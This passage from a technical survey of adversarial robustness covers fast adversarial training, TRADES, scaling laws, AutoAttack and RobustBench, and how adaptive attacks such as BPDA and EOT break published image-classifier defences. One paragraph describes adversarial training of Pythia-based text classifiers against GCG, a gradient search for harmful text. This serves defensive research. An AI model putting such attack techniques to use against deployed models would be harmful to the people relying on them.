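Zhang and colleagues approached the problem by asking what Fast-AT actually optimises. Its single step is not an exact solution of the inner problem, but it is the exact solution of a simpler one. The perturbation that Fast-AT computes is the δ in S that maximises

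(δ − z) · sign(g) − ‖δ − z‖² / (2α)

The first term grows as each pixel moves in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the second penalises distance from z. For a single pixel with a positive gradient, the expression is d − d²/(2α), where d is the distance moved. This is largest at d = α, or at the nearest limit if α is outside the permitted range. Fast-AT is therefore a bilevel problem with a linearised attacker.

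The general bilevel gradient includes an implicit term that accounts for how the attack shifts when the weights change. In this problem, that term is zero almost everywhere, because z doesn't depend on the weights and a small change in them usually leaves every sign the same. But the signs occasionally flip, and the perturbation then jumps, which makes it hard to prove anything about the algorithm.

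Fast-BAT replaces the sign with the gradient itself. The attacker now maximises

(δ − z) · g − (λ/2) ‖δ − z‖²

and the solution is δ\* = Π( z + g/λ ). A pixel with a large gradient moves further than one with a small gradient. At ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set 1/λ to 5000/255, so from z = 0 a gradient entry of 0.001 moves a pixel by 5 levels. An entry of 0.002 would move it by 10, which the projection cuts to 8.

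This perturbation changes smoothly with the weights, apart from kinks where a pixel reaches its limit, and the implicit gradient has a closed form. For pixel i,

dδ\*ᵢ/dθ = (1/λ) · ∂gᵢ/∂θ if δ\*ᵢ lies strictly inside its range, and 0 if it is at a limit

The weight update then subtracts two terms, each with its own learning rate. The first is the usual gradient of the training loss at the perturbed image. The second is the implicit term, the sum of (1/λ)(∂gᵢ/∂θ)(∂L/∂δᵢ) over the unclipped pixels.

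Zhang and colleagues evaluate both factors at δ\*, which they justify by assuming that the loss has no curvature in the input. The assumption seems to do little harm. A version that computes the curvature took a third longer and scored 49.13% under 50-step PGD, compared with 48.83% for the version that ignores it.

"Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization" presents Fast-BAT as needing no explicit regularisation. However, if the attack and the training use the same loss, the implicit term in the update equals the gradient of (1/2λ) Σ gᵢ², where gᵢ is the loss gradient with respect to pixel i and the sum covers the unclipped pixels. The update therefore penalises large input gradients, which may explain part of Fast-BAT's benefit.

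### Speed and robustness of the fast methods

Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18, another 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with each method and kept the best checkpoint. The table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, both averaged over ten runs, with the same ε in training and testing. The times are for ε = 8/255.

| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Minutes |
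|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.39 / 41.87 | 44.15 / 12.49 | 7.7 |
| Free, m = 8 | 79.59 / 39.39 | 35.00 / 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.71 / 43.24 | 58.29 / 17.97 | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97 / 45.19 | 68.16 / 18.79 | 20.5 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 81.97 / 41.73 | 68.04 / 15.40 | – |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.43 / 47.05 | 61.55 / 22.99 | 121.5 |

Fast-AT took 23.1 seconds per epoch, Fast-BAT 61.4 and gradient alignment 75.3. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, Fast-BAT's accuracy was 3.3 points higher than Fast-AT's under AutoAttack and 2.4 points lower on clean data. The standard deviations of the AutoAttack scores were below 0.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

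Seven-step PGD was still the most robust method at both values of ε. At 8/255 it beat Fast-BAT by 1.9 points but took six times as long. At 16/255 its lead grew to 4.2 points, although its clean accuracy was 6.6 points lower. Based on the number of passes, seven-step PGD should take four times as long as Fast-AT, but it took almost sixteen times as long. Some of the difference may be due to the low-precision arithmetic that Fast-AT uses to speed up training.

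Fast-AT became unreliable at ε = 16/255, where its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.3 points even with early stopping. Without early stopping, its robustness dropped sharply at any ε above 8/255. Two-step PGD avoided this drop, contrary to what Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the starting point, which was random in their tests and the clean image in the earlier ones. Fast-BAT also depends on its starting point, z, which by default comes from an extra gradient step without taking the sign. With a purely random z, clean accuracy at 16/255 fell from 68.16% to 43.42%.

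Robey and colleagues object that Fast-BAT's formulation is only "pseudo-bilevel". In a true bilevel problem, the weights alone determine what the attacker optimises, but in Fast-BAT the attacker's objective also contains z, which changes at random from one update to the next. The objection is correct by definition, but minimising the average loss over all random starts would repair the formulation. A more serious limitation is that the attacker solves a linearised problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the bias and variance of its gradients, Fast-BAT approaches a point where the gradient of its own objective is close to zero, but the proof doesn't extend to the worst-case loss over the ball.

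### Why robust classifiers may be less accurate

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy, as the free-training table shows. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructed a problem in which no training method could avoid such a loss.

Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two kinds of features. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95, say, and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, each equal to ηy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one alone barely predicts the label, but their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

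An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't change the sign of a value of 1.

The conflict between clean and robust accuracy applies to every other classifier too. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those and must follow the weak features in the rest. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. The 95% of examples with a correct strong feature then look like clean examples in which only the weak features are right, so the classifier follows the weak features, and is wrong, in at least four fifths of them. Its robust accuracy is therefore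 at most 0.95 × 20%, or 19%.

This bound holds even with unlimited training data, but it assumes that the best robust feature is imperfect and that the attacker can reverse every other feature. The construction proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but it doesn't establish how much of the accuracy lost on photographs is unavoidable.

### The TRADES objective

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from a division of the errors into two groups. An image counts against robust accuracy either because the classifier gets the unaltered version wrong, or because it gets that version right and some permitted change alters the prediction. A network with 93% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy has 7% of images in the first group and 19% in the second. TRADES gives each group its own term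 and minimises the average of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list departs from the first. The second term is meant to keep the prediction stable, so it doesn't use the correct label.

Suppose there are two classes, and the worst permitted change to an image reduces the probability of the correct class to 0.6. Ordinary adversarial training assigns this image a loss of 0.51, whatever the network outputs for the clean version. With TRADES and β = 5, the loss is 1.24 if the clean probability is 0.9 and 0.46 if it is 0.7, so the less confident, more stable network has the lower loss. With β = 0.5, the losses are 0.22 and 0.37, so the more confident network has the lower loss.

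TRADES can improve both robust and clean accuracy. In tests by Jia and colleagues, it scored 1.7 points higher than early-stopped PGD training under AutoAttack and slightly higher on clean data.

### Whether more data narrows the gap

Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness is also difficult because robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. If so, part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 comes from having only 50,000 training images, and more images should reduce it. Theory alone doesn't settle whether they would, since Chen and colleagues showed in 2020 that more data widens the gap between robust and standard models in some settings.

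Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that clean accuracy and robustness can improve together. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on the original images had a clean accuracy of about 87% and scored 44.04% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic samples, reached 93.68% and 73.71%. It also used a better loss, a larger architecture and far more compute, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole improvement. Since both figures rose, the older network was evidently far from any unavoidable trade-off between them. The best ordinary classifiers are still more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, at close to 100%.

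### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far this progress could continue. They trained Wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Diffusion models and related generators supplied the images, and in the runs used for fitting, each network generally saw each image only once. To measure quality, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better ones. The main formula that they fitted to the loss is

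loss = A/Nʳ + B/Dˢ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains however large they become. B and E also depend on the FID. The loss here is the TRADES loss with β = 5.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed compute budget. Training compute is proportional to N × D, at about 7,822 arithmetic operations per parameter per image. The usual figure for a language model is 6 per parameter per token. Part of the difference arises because adversarial training takes nine times as much compute, and much of the rest because convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in the image. For the lowest loss on a given budget, N should grow as the budget to the power s/(r + s), which was 0.48 for good synthetic data. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore three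 times as large and trains on 3.3 times as many images. With poor synthetic data, more of the budget should go to the network.

These predictions worked well within the range of the experiments. The previous record network, with 267 million parameters, scored 70.69% under AutoAttack, but the fits implied that it was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million parameters and the same budget scored 71.59%. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%, so this level of robustness no longer requires training on real photographs, although the image generators were presumably trained on some.

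The long-range forecast is much less certain because it extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude in compute. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect synthetic data and unlimited compute. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs, while their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations.

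Whether the loss plateaus also depends on the formula fitted to the data. Another fit, which follows the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, has no constant term and so no plateau. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the minimum of 0.55 or 0.56 given by the two formulas with a constant term. The data appear compatible with both a plateau and continued improvement, though all three fits imply that achieving robustness through scaling alone would take a great deal of compute.

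### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original content. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

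On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The researchers treated an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example because a horse had come to look like a deer. Most of the rest no longer showed any clear object.

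The study is small, and its participants were the researchers themselves. Their accuracy on the unaltered images was below 90%, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. But the attacks targeted the network, and people might do worse on images optimised to fool people. Both the 90.46% figure and the plateau are so uncertain that the match between them could easily be a coincidence.

Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that an ε of 8/255 always preserves an image's meaning. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack would be 79.49%. This correction favours the network, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among those it misclassified. They also report preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes trains a network to label an image a horse when it looks like a deer, and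 a stronger attacker, learned or not, could make this more common.

### Larger vision models and text classifiers

Later work suggests that larger models and more training data improve robustness elsewhere too, but at different rates. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 leading vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the attack success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, were more robust than others trained on far larger but less selective collections.

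These figures are compatible with the even split between network size and data that Bartoldson and colleagues recommend. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training objective, so the averages may partly reflect those differences. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and objective matter more than scale. They also fine-tuned a standard 50-layer network on adversarial examples, which improved its resistance to structural changes in images but not to changes in colour.

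*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much compute adversarial training needs before GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for harmful text, succeeds less than 10% of the time against text classifiers. The classifiers are built from Pythia language models of several sizes. In a case study on spam detection, the required compute grew roughly as model size to the power 0.6, so a model ten times as large would need about four times as much. Pretraining a model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute for this family, so the compute needed for the defence falls relative to pretraining as the models grow.

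The attack used in training mattered a great deal. After training on a weaker attack that tries random tokens, no model of any size reached the 10% target. The target is defined for GCG with 128 search steps, so the measured compute is the amount needed to resist that attack, and resisting a stronger one could take more.

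## Benchmark results with AutoAttack and RobustBench

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare when each team chooses its own attacks. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks with fixed settings. RobustBench publicly ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has reported one.

### APGD's automatic step size

The first two attacks in AutoAttack use APGD. Croce and Hein designed it because PGD with a fixed step size usually stops making progress after a few steps, and the best step size differs between networks.

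APGD explores the whole ball at first and later refines its best candidate. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to take any pixel from one end of its range to the other. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, the algorithm checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since the previous check and the step size wasn't halved then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best image so far.

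Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy as the objective, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was small. The networks' average accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful PGD version and 54.00% under APGD. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered the average accuracy under APGD to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step-size rule.

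### The DLR loss

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and so on are all the logits from highest to lowest, then

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, so DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. The denominator makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Suppose the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. DLR is then −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the prediction nor the DLR.

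The cross-entropy does depend on the scale, as the attack on GAIRAT showed. Its gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, and when the logits are multiplied by 100, the largest of these probabilities is about e⁻²⁰⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero and PGD cannot move. Croce and Hein found nearly this problem in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. The network's accuracy was 79.67% under APGD on the cross-entropy and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

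AutoAttack uses a targeted version, APGD-T, that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

DLRₜ = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the original one would cancel the numerator whenever t had the third-highest logit. The loss would then stay at −1 under small changes to the image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. APGD-T runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 covers every wrong class.

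### FAB, Square and the worst case

FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than maximizing the loss within a fixed ball. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class with a flat surface, moves the image towards that surface and repeats. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the change is within ε. Square, the fourth attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image, queries the network after each and keeps those that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so zero or misleading gradients don't stop it.

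An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because a single adversarial example shows that the network can be fooled on that image. The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that four networks from Croce and Hein's test still classify correctly. Three of the networks use unusual defences. Pang and colleagues changed the training loss, Chan and colleagues regularised the network's gradients, and Xiao and colleagues kept only the largest activations in each layer.

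| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.40 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.50 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

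Each attack fails badly on at least one network, although APGD-T came within 12 points of the strongest single attack on every network in the full test. Averaging over attacks would be misleading. For example, the network by Pang and colleagues would score 31%, even though every test image has a known adversarial example for it.

Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks without random components had lower accuracy than their original papers reported, and the remaining one was within 0.03 points of its reported figure. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

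### The rules of RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes three kinds of network from its ranking. The first is networks whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs, so the version of curriculum training that relied on rounding would not qualify. The second is networks with random components, because they can classify the same image differently on each run and the noise obscures the gradient. The third is networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input before classifying it, because backpropagating through the solver takes a great deal of computation or is impossible. These defences often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust, and each needs an attack designed for it.

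RobustBench shows two accuracies under attack for each network, one from AutoAttack and the best known value, which is the lowest that any attack has achieved. The best known value determines the rank. AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square, a gradient-free attack, lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the three gradient-based attacks, since it should not do better than attacks with full knowledge of the network. Croce and colleagues introduced the warning after Square, run from 30 random starts, cut the accuracy of the network by Xiao and colleagues from 18.50% to 7.40%.

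In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, the two columns differ for 16 of 99 entries. Eleven of the differences are at most 0.13 points and mostly come from adding one more general-purpose attack. The other five range from 0.4 to 11 points. All five of those networks have unusual components, but the warning appears for only two. For the remaining 83 entries, equal figures may mean that AutoAttack is hard to beat or that nobody has seriously tried to beat it.

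### MeanSparse

MeanSparse accounts for two of those five entries. It modifies a network after adversarial training. If an internal feature is close to its average value, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which should erase the small shifts that an attacker causes. For example, with an average of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, a feature of 2.2 becomes 2.0 and a feature of 2.5 stays the same.

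The replacement also causes backpropagation to give some features a gradient of zero. A small change to the feature of 2.2, for example, doesn't alter the output, although a larger one would. Because this happens to only some features at a time, the network as a whole still has non-zero gradients and satisfies the rules.

An attacker can avoid the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real network forwards but, when computing gradients, replaces the operation that causes the problem with a smooth one, such as one that leaves every feature unchanged. The table compares three MeanSparse networks with the networks they modify, using figures from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings. The last column gives results for APGD with BPDA.

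| Data and network | Original network, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse seemed to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under the better attack, all three modified networks score below the originals, and MeanSparse drops from first place to second on both datasets. These scores are upper bounds, so they don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they give no evidence that it helps. A two-point error is larger than most gains that papers on learned attacks report.

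### Learned attacks in the CIFAR-10 standings

The CIFAR-10 leader, with 73.71% robust accuracy, is the best network from the scaling-law study by Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench lists 300 million additional synthetic images for it, while the study reports 500 million samples, which probably include repeats. In a copy of the ranking from around the end of 2020, the leader had 65.87%. The newest entries in the April 2026 copy date from 2024, so the record had stood for almost two years, though a lack of submissions could explain this.

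Few of the methods with learned attackers appear on RobustBench. L2L and the learned optimiser of Xiong and Hsieh have no entry. The table lists the methods that do appear, along with others for comparison. AWP is one of the methods that Jia and colleagues combined with LAS-AT. The Gowal and diffusion-model rows are from work on larger networks and synthetic data.

| Method | Network | Extra training images | Unaltered images | Best known |
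|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| Better diffusion models | WRN-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| LAS-AT | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.66 | 57.61 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| LAS-AT | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.98 | 56.26 |
| AWP | WRN-34-10 | none | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| FAT | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.52 | 53.51 |
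| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| L2LDA | ResNet-20 | none | 78.91 | 34.95 |

LAS-AT has only a tiny lead over the best comparable networks. It is nine test images ahead of AWP on WRN-34-10 and 0.47 points ahead of Gowal and colleagues on WRN-70-16. Sampling 10,000 test images alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about half a point. Jia and colleagues found a larger gain of 1.6 points over AWP, but they measured it against their own AWP network, which scored only 53.90%. Their comparison is better evidence about the learned settings because they kept more of the training the same. The ranking shows how little those settings add to the best published result.

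L2LDA has by far the lowest score of the group, but its ResNet-20 is a much smaller network, so its score is weak evidence about learned attackers. FAT scores 53.51% here but 47.48% in the tests by Jia and colleagues, so the two FAT networks must differ in how they were trained. The higher score is close to the 53.42% of early-stopped PGD training on a wider network.

Extra data has a much larger effect than LAS-AT. With the WRN-70-16 architecture, the best known accuracy is 57.14% without extra images, 65.87% with extra photographs, 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. The total gain of 13.6 points is about thirty times LAS-AT's lead on the same architecture, though the training methods also changed somewhat.

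Larger networks help most when there is enough data. With the same 100 million synthetic images, an 18-layer network reaches 58.50%, WRN-28-10 reaches 63.38% and WRN-70-16 reaches 66.10%. The 18-layer network scores higher than the much larger LAS-AT network trained without extra images. A learned attack might still raise the score of a network trained with 50 million synthetic images, but no entry combines the two.

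### CIFAR-100 and the choice of target class

The CIFAR-100 leader uses 50 million synthetic images and has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack. LAS-AT scores 30.77% on WRN-34-10, 1.9 points above AWP on the same architecture, so the learned settings look more useful on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A newer method that changes the TRADES-style loss reaches 31.91% on WRN-34-10 without extra images or a learned attack.

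With 100 classes, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of the 99 wrong classes. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) asked whether those nine are the best targets. In a linear classifier, the distance from an image to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two classes' logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. Suppose the logit of class A is 2 below that of the correct class and the logit of class B is 3 below, and the gradient differences have lengths 1 and 3. The boundary with A is 2 away and the boundary with B is 1 away, so B is the better target even though its logit is lower.

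MALT calculates this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, or all 99 on CIFAR-100, and runs APGD-T on the nine closest. Neural networks aren't linear, but their gradients seem to change slowly enough near an image for this ranking to be useful. For one ImageNet photograph, MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit.

MALT barely changed measured robustness. It lowered the top-ranked CIFAR-100 model's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. Across nine networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the reduction was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points. MALT also broke every image that AutoAttack broke, without using FAB or Square. It needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and ran about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet.

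The result suggests that poor target selection hardly distorts the rankings of ordinary adversarially trained networks. It does not support the same conclusion for networks like MeanSparse, because MALT relies on the same gradients as APGD.

### ImageNet

RobustBench limits perturbations to ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, half the limit for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of accuracies are not comparable. In Croce and Hein's original test, the one ImageNet network at this limit had 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. Networks were far more robust by 2024, as the table shows for the five that Melamed and colleagues tested on 5,000 images.

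| Network | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.18 | 59.90 | 59.84 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.20 | 58.88 | 58.82 |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified | 77.02 | 57.96 | 57.94 |
| Swin-B | 76.22 | 56.56 | 56.54 |
| ConvNeXt-B, modified | 76.00 | 56.52 | 56.48 |

Swin and ConvNeXt are newer architectures, and the letters B and L stand for base and large. The large Swin network scores 3.3 points above the base version. MALT's improved targeting changes the number of images the large network classifies correctly by only three. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trains a giant vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, and reports new ImageNet records under AutoAttack, again from more data and a larger model.

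### Limits of a fixed set of attacks

Developers know exactly which attacks their networks will face, so they can try many designs and publish the one that scores best. Some of those designs will score well only because AutoAttack is bad at attacking them, which can happen even when no one intends to cheat. Croce and colleagues therefore invite attacks from outside researchers, but these take time and arrive for only some entries. They also warn that a high rank doesn't guarantee safety in deployment, since real attackers need not stay within the ball.

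AutoAttack's figures are also only upper bounds, and only a proof can show how loose they are. The network in 92nd place, trained for provable robustness, scores 32.64% under AutoAttack and has a proved accuracy of 32.24%, so at most 40 of the 10,000 test images are in doubt. AutoAttack also came within a percentage point of the proved bound for the MNIST network mentioned earlier. Both cases suggest that its figures can be nearly exact, but both networks had training that makes proofs easier and may make attacks easier too. No one has a proof to compare with AutoAttack's figures for the networks at the top of the ranking.

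## Published defences broken by adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. Researchers have therefore re-evaluated many published defences with adaptive attacks, and most of the defences were much less robust than their developers had reported.

### Three forms of gradient masking

The most common reason is gradient masking, in which following the gradient doesn't lead an attacker to nearby adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined defences whose design makes gradient masking unavoidable. They described three forms of it and developed attack techniques to overcome each one.

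Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.5 − 2r, where r is the input rounded to the nearest 0.1, and a positive score means the classification is correct. An input of 0.22 rounds to 0.2 and scores 0.1. A tiny change to the input leaves r the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the input. BPDA, the method that exposed MeanSparse, computes the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged. This gives a gradient of −2, so the attacker increases the input to lower the score. An input of 0.26 rounds to 0.3 and scores −0.1, so the classifier is wrong.

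The same approximation works for any step whose output is close to its input, such as a filter that removes noise. For other steps the attacker needs a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker still has to use the real step in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function there too, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

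Defences that alter the input or the network at random produce stochastic gradients. Attackers counter this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws at each attack step. For example, suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1, but each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and raises that figure to 98%.

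Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop on each input before classifying it. If each pass through the loop halves the gradient, 50 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. An attacker can avoid this problem by reparametrising the search. For example, if the loop replaces each input with the closest image that an image generator can produce, the attacker can search over the generator's inputs instead of over pixels. The loop leaves any image found this way unchanged, so the attacker can skip the loop when computing gradients.

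Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%, because imperfections in its implementation defeated an attack that should have worked in theory. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, consistent with its published results.

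### Thirteen defences and their developers' own adaptive attacks

After this, developers began to design adaptive attacks against their own defences. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defence papers that included such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen recent defences they chose, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. They write that almost all thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks, although in their own case reports they found none in at least two.

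Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they didn't choose defences based on whether the attacks succeeded, and every team of developers that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

The table shows six of the results as percentages of CIFAR-10 images. The first figure is the developers' reported result or a reproduction of it, and ε is about 8/255 except where stated.

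| Defence | Before | After | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0 | 0.16 | Average gradients over 20,000 nearby points |
| Error-correcting codes | 57 | under 5 | Remove numerically unstable operations |
| Ensemble diversity, ε = 0.01 | 48.4 | 0 | Use larger and more steps, then a second attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57 | 43.9 | Compute gradients through the random mixing |
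| ME-Net | 35 | 15 | Average over the random masks |
| Adversarially trained detectors | 30 | 11 | Use a new loss for each wrong class |

Mixup inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. The network scored 42.5% without the blending, so the defence added little or nothing. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image.

K-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest activations in order to make the gradients useless. Its 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack therefore overstated its robustness. Ordinary adversarial training gives the same architecture over 40%, so the defence made adversarial training worse. An adversarially trained version of ME-Net also fell below ordinary adversarial training, at 32%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such losses to the defence stopping the training attack from finding adversarial examples, so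 that the network never learns to resist them.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami's 2019 defence trains several networks, each of which predicts one digit of a binary codeword. Each class has its own codeword, and the defence chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the outputs. If the codeword is 0011 for cats and 0101 for ships, the defence classifies outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 as a cat. Because each network learns a different task, a perturbation that fools one should be less likely to fool the others.

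Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure can't be close to the true robust accuracy, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and any single label is right for only about a tenth of the images. Verma and Swami nevertheless cited the fall in accuracy at larger ε as evidence against gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. Each network's output goes through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1, and then through a logarithm and a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The attack's cross-entropy then takes another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable. For example, the sigmoid of 20 differs from 1 by only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds away, so the computed slope of the sigmoid is zero.

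The attackers removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with the margin loss from the C&W attack, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, from five random starts each, and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step, not just the last. This reduced accuracy to below 5%.

### Adversarially trained detectors

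Some defences fail for reasons other than gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues to withstand their attacks, because its parts were simple and its developers had tested it carefully.

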